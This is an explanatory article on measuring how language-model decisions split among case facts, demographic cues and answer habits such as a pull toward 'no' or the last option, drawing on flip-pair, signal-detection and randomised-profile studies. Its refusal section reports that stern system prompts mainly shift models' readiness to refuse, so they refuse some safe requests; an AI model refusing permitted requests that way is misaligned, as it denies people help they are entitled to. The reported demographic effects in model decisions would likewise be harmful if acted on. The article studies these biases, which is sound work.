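# Attributing language model decisions to input features and systematic biases

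## What does it mean to divide a model's decision among its causes?

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) based on the text so far. Companies and researchers use these models to make decisions: whether to approve a loan, which of two candidates to prefer, what mark an essay deserves. Attribution is the attempt to work out how much of a decision came from each of its sources. Part of it should come from the facts of the case. Part may come from a name or an age mentioned in the prompt, and part from tendencies that affect the model's answers to every prompt, such as a leaning toward "yes". The answer alone does not show how much each source contributed, since a model that approves a strong application might have approved a weak one too.

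### From token probabilities to a decision

Suppose a prompt describes a loan applicant and asks for a yes or a no. At the point where the answer is due, the model's probabilities cover its whole vocabulary. "Yes" might have 0.60, "no" 0.15, and openings such as "Based" or "I" the rest. To get a decision out of this, researchers keep only the permitted answers and rescale them to sum to one:

rescaled p(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

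In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) read the decisions of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 this way on 70 yes/no questions. They checked that "yes" and "no" together held more than 0.99 of the probability on average. The procedure works with any number of options. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) label the options (A), (B) and so on, end the prompt right before the label, and rescale the labels' probabilities to sum to 1.

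If the permitted answers held little of the probability before rescaling, the rescaled number describes a reply that the model would rarely give. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the text that instruction-tuned models of the time actually wrote, and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the text. The concern was greatest for sensitive questions, where a refusal is likely. Newer models can also reason at length before answering, which a first-token reading misses. Duan and colleagues report that reasoning added five to ten percentage points of accuracy to each open model they ran in both modes, so reasoning quite often changes the answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reads moral choices from the first token of five models with reasoning off, and states explicitly that treating this probability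 as the model's preference is an assumption.

For many closed models, the probabilities are not available. A researcher then has to estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers, which introduces sampling error. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this with about 1.35 million calls to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Why contributions add as log-odds

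Most methods divide the log-odds of the decision and leave the probability itself alone. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's:

log-odds = ln( p(yes) / p(no) )

Zero means both answers are equally likely, and a positive number means "yes" is more likely. The 0.80 above becomes ln 4, or about 1.39.

The simplest reason to switch from probabilities to log-odds is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the same change in log-odds moves them less near those limits. Adding 1.0 to the log-odds raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because, if a model already approves nearly everyone in the comparison group, a preference for another group barely shows in the probabilities.

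Log-odds are also close to the model's own arithmetic. A model computes a raw score for every token, then exponentiates each score and divides by the total to get probabilities. In the ratio p(yes)/p(no) the total cancels, which leaves

log-odds = score(yes) − score(no)

So rescaling to the permitted answers changes the probability but not the log-odds. Each raw score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final layer, so anything that adds to those numbers adds to the log-odds. The effects of two facts in a prompt still may not add up, because the earlier layers can combine the facts in almost any way.

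There is a further argument from probability theory. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, takes an additive form on this scale:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

A reasoner who starts with a leaning and then sees independent pieces of evidence should therefore add them all up as log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models do this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 example exchanges whose answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. At the same time, they pushed its internal activations toward or away from the persona. An additive formula that treats the push as a shift in the prior and the examples as evidence predicted held-out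 answer probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that a small model adds up many examples of one kind, but weaker evidence that models add up different kinds of features, such as an income and a surname.

### One loan decision in three parts

Take a model that screens loan applications, with made-up numbers. For an ordinary file, the log-odds of "yes" is +0.4. This is the default tendency, a pull toward an answer that is there whatever the case. A strong file, with a high income and no missed payments, adds 1.5. That is content: facts that the decision should rest on. The prompt also contains a cue, a detail that signals the applicant's identity or status without changing any relevant fact, and the cue takes away 0.3. Then

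log-odds = 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.6

which is a probability of 0.83. Without the cue the sum would be 1.9 and the probability 0.87. Statisticians call the constant at the front the intercept, and a model of this form additive.

Huang argues that the +0.4 could reflect a preference for the favourable verdict on borrowers, for the word "yes", or for the position of "yes" on the page, because a yes/no question combines all three in one token.

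The additive form also depends on the scale. The cue lowers the log-odds by 0.3 on either file. It lowers the probability by seven percentage points on the ordinary file (0.60 to 0.52) and four on the strong one (0.87 to 0.83), so someone who looked only at probabilities might conclude that strong applicants are partly protected from it.

### When the sources interact

Now suppose that the cue also makes the model discount a good record, at a cost of a further 0.6 whenever the cue and the strong file occur together. There are four possible prompts:

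| Prompt | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file, no cue | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Strong file, no cue | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary file, cue | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Strong file, cue | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The extra −0.6 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that arises only when both sources are present. How much of the final 1.0 is due to the cue? If we add the file first and the cue second, the file gets +1.5 and the cue −0.9. In the opposite order the cue gets −0.3 and the file +0.9. We could also cut the interaction in half, for +1.2 and −0.6. Every one of these splits adds up to 1.0 once the default is included, and the four measurements give no reason to prefer one. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gets its own section later, averages over the orders and so arrives at the halves.)

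The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) illustrates the difficulty in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner does the laying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be a senseless way to divide the credit. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of an individual event is due to each. On that view, any rule for splitting the −0.6 is a convention, which one can defend but not derive from the data.

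Changing the scale can sometimes make an interaction disappear. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, give an example from medicine. Compared with people exposed to neither hazard, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of lung cancer, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. If the risks multiplied, the last figure would be about 221; if the excess risks added, it would be 30.9. The data therefore show a large interaction on the multiplicative scale but no statistically significant one on the additive scale. A change of scale cannot remove an interaction in which a factor helps one group and harms another. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against choosing a scale for its tidiness when nobody can interpret the result, and note that untransformed probability may be more useful for public health because it translates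 into numbers of people.

The same advice applies to the loan. Among a thousand strong applicants with the cue, the drop from 0.87 to 0.73 means about 140 fewer approvals if the bank samples the model's answer, but no fewer if it always takes the more likely answer. The log-odds are the same whichever method the bank uses.

### Three quantities with one name

Researchers use "attribution" for at least three quantities, and in the loan example each comes out as a different number.

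One measure of a cause's contribution is the effect of changing that cause alone. Deleting the cue from the strong applicant's prompt raises the log-odds from 1.0 to 1.9, so the cue's effect is −0.9. This is the number to use when considering whether to redact the cue. Effects measured this way may not add up to the total change. Replacing the strong file with an ordinary one lowers the log-odds by 0.9, so the file's effect is +0.9 and the two effects sum to zero, even though the file and cue together raised the log-odds from 0.4 to 1.0.

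Shares of credit for one decision add up to the total change by construction. When the interaction is split equally between the file and the cue, their shares of +1.2 and −0.6 sum to the 0.6 change in log-odds. But the cue's share of −0.6 doesn't match the effect of any single change to these prompts. Deleting the cue changes the log-odds by 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the file.

The remaining quantity is the share of the variance in the model's scores, over many decisions, that is associated with differences in the cue. Suppose, in the version without an interaction, that half of the applicants carry the cue, regardless of how strong their files are. If half the files are strong, the cue accounts for about 4% of the variance in log-odds. If the bank screens applicants beforehand so that 98% of the files are strong, the cue's share rises to about 34%. In both pools, the cue lowers the log-odds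 by exactly 0.3 for each applicant who carries it.

Lewontin's main complaint about such shares is that they describe a particular population at a particular time, but people mistake them for predictions about what an intervention would do. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. In the interacting version, with both halves evenly mixed, the variance of the scores is 0.47. Deleting the cue from every prompt raises it to 0.56, because the files then have a larger effect on the scores.

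*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) relates credit to variance by writing a model's output as a baseline, plus an effect for each input, plus an interaction for each group of inputs. The values of these terms in one case give the credit for that decision, and their variances over a population give the global shares. Such a decomposition always exists but is not generally unique, and the variances add up to the output's total variance only if the inputs are independent, which incomes, names and neighbourhoods are not.

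Averaging over cases can also mislead by producing a result that matches none of them. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using twelve sets of short stories per model, and tested whether the choices fit a ranking of moral principles. For four of the models, the averaged probabilities fit a ranking with care for others' physical welfare at the top and loyalty at the bottom. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve sets that went into it. An average contribution across a thousand loan files could similarly fail to represent any single file.

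### The reference

All of these numbers depend on the reference, which is the prompt, person or condition from which the bank measures. The strong file's +1.5 is relative to an ordinary file. If the bank used the strong file as its reference instead, the intercept would be 1.9, a strong file would add nothing, and an ordinary file would add −1.5. In the interacting version, the cue's effect at the reference would be −0.9 instead of −0.3. The decisions would stay the same.

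Attribution requires a reference to compare the decision with, because explanations are comparisons. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a review of the social science of explanation, according to which people answer "Why P rather than Q?", often without stating Q. *The Explanation Game* (2019) applies this to attribution methods. Existing methods give different results for the same prediction because each uses a different reference, often as a technical detail that is easy to miss. The paper argues that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately.

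The choice of baseline is partly a matter of convenience. Tamkin and colleagues compared every group with a 60-year-old white man. They chose white and male as historically privileged categories, and 60 because it was the average age in their data and simplified the statistics. A negative number therefore means that a group fares worse than this man, though the model may still approve that group at a high rate. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) uses a prompt with every word replaced by an underscore. He cautions that this is a defined baseline, not a neutral respondent, because a model may react strongly to a line of underscores.

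A reference can also be a whole population, in which case correlations between features can affect the attribution. Suppose the model ignores postcodes, but postcodes predict income. If the method fills in a missing income using the postcode, the postcode gets credit, because learning it changes the expected decision. If the method draws the missing income from the population at large, the postcode gets no credit, but the method may score applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. Fumagalli and colleagues treat both as legitimate decompositions, but only drawing from the population at large correctly shows here whether the model itself uses postcodes.

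### Influence and bias

An input's influence is how the output changes when that input changes. Calling the influence a bias adds the judgment that the input should count for less in this task, or not at all. For example, the questions used by Tamkin and colleagues include whether to approve an organ transplant and whether to approve a merchandise return. Suppose a model's log-odds of approval fell by 0.5 for older people in both. This would be hard to defend for the return. For the transplant, some people would defend it because older recipients might gain fewer years of life from the organ, and others would reject that reasoning. Measuring an influence is therefore not enough to determine whether it is a bias.

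Sorting the prompt into content and cues doesn't avoid the problem either. A researcher who classes age as a cue has made the judgement before running any prompts. Tamkin and colleagues call their coefficient a discrimination score, where zero means no discrimination, but they leave open whether and how far to correct a model that favours historically disadvantaged groups. They provide the measurement, and prompts that reduce the effect, to whoever has to decide.

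An influence of zero can also be considered a fault. For example, most lenders would object if a loan model's log-odds did not change at all when an applicant had missed a year of payments.

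## How can a model's default answer be separated from its view of the case?

Suppose a bank asks a model "Do you approve this loan? Answer yes or no" and the model answers "no". That answer rejects the loan, but it is also the word "no" and the second option listed, so it may reflect a weak application or only a habit of choosing that word or position. Repeating the question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often the model answers "no", but a researcher has to change the question to separate these explanations, because the verdict, word and position coincide in every repetition.

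### Subtracting the answer to an empty prompt

An older solution is to measure the model's default answer on a prompt that contains no case. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the work of Zhao and colleagues (2021), who showed that models classifying text from a few examples favour the label that most of the examples carry, the label of the last example, and words that are common in general. They therefore gave the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", estimated its bias from the answer, and corrected the real answers for that bias. In log-odds, the correction amounts to a subtraction. If an empty application form gets log-odds of +0.4 for "yes", one subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of every real application.

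This correction takes only one extra prompt, and models still need something like it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that some current models lean extremely toward "yes" and others toward "no". But the +0.4 still combines habits about word, position and verdict. The correction also assumes that the model has the same habit on an empty form as on a full one. Crossed formats avoid that assumption by asking about the real case in several forms, which differ in ways that separate the three habits.

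### Flip pairs

A crossed format is built from flip pairs, Huang's term for two questions that pose the same decision but reverse one feature of the answer. For the loan, the pair could be "Do you approve this loan?" and "Do you oppose this loan?" Favouring the applicant means answering "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Let p(+) be the probability of the favourable answer when that answer is "yes", and p(−) its probability when it is "no". If the model likes the application, both go up. If the model likes the word "yes", p(+) goes up and p(−) goes down. Writing z for the stance and b for the pull of the word,

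p(+) = 1/2 + z/2 + b/2

p(−) = 1/2 + z/2 − b/2

Adding the two lines removes b, and subtracting them removes z:

z = p(+) + p(−) − 1

b = p(+) − p(−)

Both z and b run from −1 to +1. Say the model answers "yes" to the approve question 80% of the time and "no" to the oppose question 50% of the time. Then z = 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3 and b = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the model mildly favours the loan and leans toward "yes" by the same amount. Using only the approve question would give a stance of 0.6, twice the value of z, and using only the oppose question would give 0, or no view.

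The arithmetic needs room for both answers to move. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that when one phrasing is stuck at 0 or 100%, half of the cut-off excess remains in the average. Suppose a model would favour the loan with probability 0.9, and its habit adds or subtracts 0.2. The two phrasings should give 1.1 and 0.7, but a probability stops at 1.0, so the average comes out as 0.85. (Saturation can also hide a pull entirely, which matters when comparing models and comes up in a later section.)

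### Separating the word from its position

The pair above still has a flaw. "Answer yes or no" prints "yes" first, so b could be a pull toward the word or toward the first place. The remedy is to ask both questions again with the options reversed:

| Question | Favourable answer | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| Approve? Yes or no | yes | first |
| Oppose? Yes or no | no | last |
| Approve? No or yes | yes | last |
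| Oppose? No or yes | no | first |

In the top two rows, the word and position effects act in the same direction, so b = word + position. In the bottom two, they act in opposite directions, so b = word − position. The word effect is therefore half the sum of the two values of b, and the position effect is half their difference.

These word and position biases can be large. With reasoning off and "yes" printed first, Huang measured b at −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where −1 would mean answering "no" to both questions every time. The word accounts for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so the model leaned heavily toward "no" and somewhat toward the last option. With "no" printed first, the two biases partly offset each other, and b is −0.49.

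### Verdict attachment

So far "yes" has always meant an affirmative verdict, so a bias toward "yes" could be a bias toward the word itself or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang distinguishes these by replacing the words with neutral labels. The prompt asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other versions swap which letter means yes and which option is printed first. With the two verbs, this makes eight versions of each question.

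Each affirmative answer counts as +1 and each negative answer as −1. The plain average over the eight versions is the verdict attachment, the preference for the affirmative verdict that remains when word, label and position are balanced. Reversing the sign of the answers to the oppose questions before averaging gives the stance, since affirming opposition counts against the proposal. Reversing the sign wherever "B" means yes gives the pull of the letter, and reversing it wherever the affirmative option stands last gives the pull of the position. In each average, the other three effects cancel because each enters four times with a plus and four times with a minus.

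OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had a verdict attachment of +0.42 and a stance of −0.28. These values imply that it chose the affirmative letter about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of a proposal, and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed one. It leaned against the proposals overall, but it also tended to affirm whichever question it was asked.

### Huang's results for ten models

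Huang ran these crossings on 20 established moral dilemmas, on topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action follows cost-benefit reasoning and the other follows a moral rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main panel uses the other 18. The ten models ran at different reasoning settings, for 23 configurations in all. The 1.35 million trials make each average precise but cover only 18 dilemmas, and Huang computed the intervals by resampling dilemmas, not trials.

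| Configuration (reasoning off) | Contrast b, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models showed no detectable preference for either verdict, but they did favor a particular word and a particular position on the page. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about factual questions by comparing yes/no questions with multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge. It found that the bias toward "no" had more to do with the form of a negative answer than with its content. Sonnet 4.5's exact figures are somewhat uncertain because many of its replies did not fit the answer format. Only 42.6% of the planned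 sets of matching yes/no answers were complete, and its A/B result is based on 11 dilemmas.

Luna shows the opposite pattern. An auditor who flipped the question and compared answers would rank Luna among the best configurations and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst, and would miss Luna's largest component. That component also appeared with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs. Across five label pairs and three reasoning settings, all fifteen estimates of it were between +0.16 and +0.42, and their intervals excluded zero.

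Luna's row is puzzling, though. Since "yes" always affirms, the word effect in the yes/no format should include any bias toward affirming, yet it was −0.03. Either a bias toward the word "no" cancelled it out, or the bias toward affirming arises only when the answer is a label. Huang's results don't clearly settle which, but they are a reason not to assume that a figure measured in one answer format holds in another.

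Few generalisations hold across the panel. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled Luna, with verdict attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 but contrasts of at most 0.12. Both Gemini models leaned toward the first option in the yes/no format, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect leaned toward the last. Claude Opus 5 had only small effects at maximum reasoning but several larger ones with reasoning off. Every configuration had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. Some of these would arise by chance with so many comparisons, but 20 of the 23 configurations still had one after Huang corrected for that and ignored effects of 0.05 or less.

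Huang also tested Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI. The word effect was −0.49 and the position effect was −0.32, both close to the original values, so at least for this model, the effects were not specific to the original stories.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering did not always remove these habits. Where models reasoned at length, the apparent contrast moved toward zero, by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5, but its components didn't all shrink together. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect in place. (Huang collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks after the rest, so a change in the hosted model could explain part of this difference.) In GPT-5.4-mini, the contrast was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

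Luna's contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three reasoning settings, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. The flip alone would not have shown this improvement, and reasoning would have appeared to have no effect.

At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Luna produced none on 60.5%. A comparison of "reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore compare two nearly identical conditions. Researchers can detect this by checking the token counts.

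### A check with free text

If the answer format causes these pulls, a model that answers in its own words should not show them. Huang showed the models each dilemma and both courses of action, then asked what they would do, without giving a list of options to choose from. Two models from different families classified each reply as one course, the other, or no clear commitment. Both found a commitment in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies, and they agreed on which course it favored in all 22,471 of those.

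As an independent measure, Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales, in 24 forms. Across dilemmas, the free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with these ratings and correlated equally well with the stance z from the balanced binary questions. This is good evidence that balancing recovers something stable about the model's view, but weaker evidence of the stance's exact level, because two measures can correlate strongly even when one is consistently higher.

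### How far the pulls depend on the wording

The method treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but someone who would do neither could consistently answer "no" to both, and the method would wrongly count this as a pull toward "no". Huang replies that the models nearly always chose a side in free text, but this is weak evidence because the free-text prompt told them to decide. A better reply is to compare two models that were close to undecided on nearly every dilemma. Sonnet 4.5 had a word effect of −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini had one of −0.03, so being undecided does not by itself produce the "no" answers.

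Huang found a more serious limit by testing a different flip. The new version changed the whole question instead of swapping one verb, roughly as "Would you grant the loan?" differs from "Would you turn the loan down?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals, and the new intervals included zero. Its word effect, which had been almost zero, became −0.29. Huang also retested two Claude models, and their word effects became larger, at −0.85 in Sonnet 4.5 and −0.58 in Haiku 4.5.

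Random variation doesn't explain the change in Luna. When Huang sent it identical prompts again days later, individual answers often changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. The +0.42 is therefore best understood as specific to asking Luna whether it approves or opposes, rather than as a general tendency to affirm.

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, extended the crossing to eight models and six languages, with 1.1 million replies about short moral stories. They found three separate biases on plain questions. The models leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, by 0.11 on average on a scale that halves the difference between the two wordings (0.22 in the units of b above). The models also leaned toward the second of two listed statements by 0.05, and toward the statement that repeats the question's own term by 0.08. Reversing the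 order of the options doesn't remove the last bias. If the question is "Was this wrong?", "wrong" is the named term whichever option comes first, so the researcher must also ask "Was this right?"

Huang and colleagues also show that adding "not" is an unreliable way to flip a question. After a question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", a "yes" can mean that it was wrong or that it wasn't. They compared the opening word of each reply with the full sentence after it. When the opening word was interpreted by a fixed rule, it contradicted the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain ones. A flip pair that relies on negation would record much of this confusion as bias.

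### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can also separate a model's judgment from its default answer, but unlike a flip pair, it requires knowing the right answers. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint signals. A person who often reports a signal may have sharp senses or may just be quick to say "yes".

Take a set of loan files, some of which the bank should approve and some of which it should refuse. The hit rate H is the share of good files that the model approves, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of bad files that it approves. Then

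d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, not the stance. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that each file provides some amount of evidence for approval, and that the model approves files whose evidence is above a threshold. The evidence from good files and from bad files forms two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between their peaks. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive c means that approval requires more evidence.

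Suppose the bank tries two prompts:

| Prompt | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Support small businesses" | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "Protect the bank from losses" | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The model distinguishes good files from bad equally well under both prompts. If there are equal numbers of good and bad files, its accuracy is 67% under both. But it approves two-thirds of all applicants under one prompt and one-third under the other. The same thing happens in the additive loan model from the previous section, where raising the default tendency adds the same amount to the log-odds of strong and ordinary files, so the gap between them doesn't change.

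Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found a real pair like this in a test of when a model should call an external tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Gemma-2-9b therefore needs to call the tool more often, and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

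Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same analysis to refusals. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Counting a refusal as the positive response, they found an average c of 0.30 when the prompt emphasised refusing and 0.55 when it emphasised answering. All 13 models had a lower c with the prompt that emphasised refusing. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, a model with a c of 0.30 would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, compared with 74% and 4% at a c of 0.55. More explicit instructions also made models more likely to refuse, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed (2.36 to 2.41).

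So a developer who adds a stern safety prompt and sees more refusals of dangerous requests may only have moved the model's threshold for refusing. The evidence is stronger for the ten open models than for the three frontier models, which Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with 68.6% of the final labels in a sample of 105.

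### Does the separation hold?

The two formulas always produce numbers, but those numbers are valid only if something that changes just a model's readiness to give an answer changes c and not d′. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking six small open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, both before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Laubrock told the models either that 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI or that 80% did. The higher figure should make a model readier to answer "AI", but no better at recognising AI text.

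Over 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. In 24 of them, the criterion could not move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either stated share. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had such uniform answers, the criterion always shifted reliably, but d′ did so in only three. Reversing the order of the options had a similar effect, moving the criterion by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

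The separation therefore holds approximately. The change in d′ had no consistent direction, but its interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, more than chance would produce. Whether 0.14 is negligible depends on the size of the effect one wants to detect. Laubrock's main finding is that d′ fell by an average of 0.34 after assistant training. A change of prompt could account for a good part of an effect that size, so he compared models only on identical prompts and averaged over both option orders.

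Sensitivity can also reveal a failure that an answering habit can't cause. After assistant training, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts, meaning its log-odds for "AI" tended to be higher for the human texts than for the AI texts. A habit of answering "human" shifts the log-odds for all texts in the same direction, so it can't reverse their order. The model must have treated features of human writing as signs of AI.

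Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words, does not cleanly separate a model's default answer from its view of the case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, expected it to move only the criterion. He ran three small models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and measured their sensitivity, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion but also increased the measured sensitivity in every model, even though the models had not become more knowledgeable and the accuracy of one fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes which answers the model writes, so the cases differ between the two settings. Stating a base rate or reversing a list of options is a fairer test because it leaves the case unchanged.

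Cacioli also found that the two bell curves had unequal widths in all 42 conditions. When the widths are unequal, a change of threshold can look like a change in sensitivity under the simple formulas. Suppose the evidence from bad files has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from good files has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With the threshold at 1, the formulas give a d′ of 1.25. Lowering the threshold to 0 gives 0.75, although the files and the model's evidence about them haven't changed. Cacioli measured the model's confidence in its own answers, so the widths may be different for decisions about loans or refusals. Still, researchers should check the widths before interpreting a small change in d′ that accompanies a large change in c.

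### What a criterion contains

Even where the separation works, the criterion, like b in the simple flip pair, combines every reason for giving one answer more than the other, including any bias against acting or toward the word "No".

Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to split this total. They asked 44 open models about simple physical situations, such as whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scored how much each action would help on a scale from −3 to +3, and a model's criterion was the point on this scale where its rate of "Yes" crossed one half. With reasoning off, 21 models had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of them answered "Yes" less often than the rule warranted, which made them look reluctant to act.

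The researchers also asked 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant act. Reluctance to act raises the criterion in both versions, while a preference for "No" raises it in the original and lowers it in the reversed one. Half the sum of the two criteria therefore measures the reluctance, and half the difference measures the preference for "No". In four models, three of them versions of Qwen3.5, the preference for "No" added 3 to 4 points to the original criterion and the reluctance was within one point of zero, so their apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for the word. The other twelve models were still reluctant after this correction.

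The same check changed the interpretation of a training result. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations they had shifted toward acting. In one, Qwen3-8B, the criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, and none of the four showed a significant change in sensitivity. Most of the shift changed sign under the reversed questions, so on these yes/no items the training had mainly made the models say "Yes" more, not made them more willing to act. Some of the effect did go beyond saying "Yes". In the two models tested for this, it carried over to tasks without a yes/no answer, and more strongly than a plain preference for "Yes" did.

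## How much do race, gender and age weigh beside a person's qualifications?

Reversing questions and balancing the answer options separates a model's answering habits from its response to the case. That response can still depend on both an applicant's qualifications and cues such as gender or age. These effects are hard to separate in real applications because the details are correlated. Older applicants usually have longer careers, for example, so a model that rejects many of them may be reacting to their age or to outdated skills. Researchers therefore write the applications themselves and randomise the details.

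### How a randomised-profile experiment works

Economists have long sent employers matching résumés under different names, a method called a correspondence study. With a language model, a researcher can vary many more details at once. The researcher writes a case, such as a job and a résumé, with blanks for gender, race, education and years of experience. A program then fills each blank independently, so that women in the experiment are as likely as men to have ten years of experience. (A full factorial design uses every possible combination instead of a random sample.) If the model has to choose between two candidates, the program also randomises who comes first. The researcher records the decisions and fits an equation:

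log-odds of "yes" = intercept + a × woman + b × Black + c × years of experience + …

Each coefficient is the change in log-odds when one detail changes by one unit and the others stay the same. Since the program filled the blanks independently, a is close to the average log-odds for women minus the average for men. The regression also puts all the details on one scale. If a is 0.1 and c is 0.5, being a woman raises the log-odds as much as an extra fifth of a year of experience.

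These coefficients measure causal effects because the applications were randomised. Nothing else differs systematically between the men's and women's applications, so the coefficient a measures the effect of the words that signal gender. This effect is an average over the other details in the applications, so it could change with a different mix of applicants. It also includes the effect of anything else the model infers from those words. For example, a graduation date signals both age and career length, so its effect may not come from age alone.

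### The discrimination score and its replications

Many later studies followed the method of Tamkin and colleagues, who had a language model write 96 decision questions and removed those that didn't fit, such as ones where "yes" was not clearly good for the person. They filled in the remaining 70 with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gives 135 profiles per question and 9,450 prompts.

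A mixed-effects regression on the log-odds gives each of the 70 decisions its own intercept and lets each demographic effect vary from one decision to another. The discrimination score is the average effect across decisions, relative to a 60-year-old white man. The error bars need to account for the variation between decisions, because 135 versions of one visa question provide little evidence about how the language model handles loans.

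Claude 2.0 had positive scores for women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and it favoured younger people over those above 60. The score for Black applicants was positive in almost all of the 70 decisions. Rewriting the prompts in an emotional style made the effects larger and using a formal bulleted list made them smaller, but neither changed their direction. Telling the model to ignore protected characteristics, or that considering them was illegal, reduced the average score to about 0.15, while the decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals.

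Later studies mostly found effects in the same directions but of very different sizes. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) put 70 decision requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. With explicit demographic labels, both models favoured younger, female and African-American people. *Compared to What?* (2026) reran the original scenarios on two models. The average effect for Black applicants was +1.00 on the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, and +0.25 on the smaller one. The larger model also had an average effect of −0.72 for 100-year-olds. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was statistically significant on either model after correction for multiple tests, so even the large averages are weak evidence of a consistent effect.

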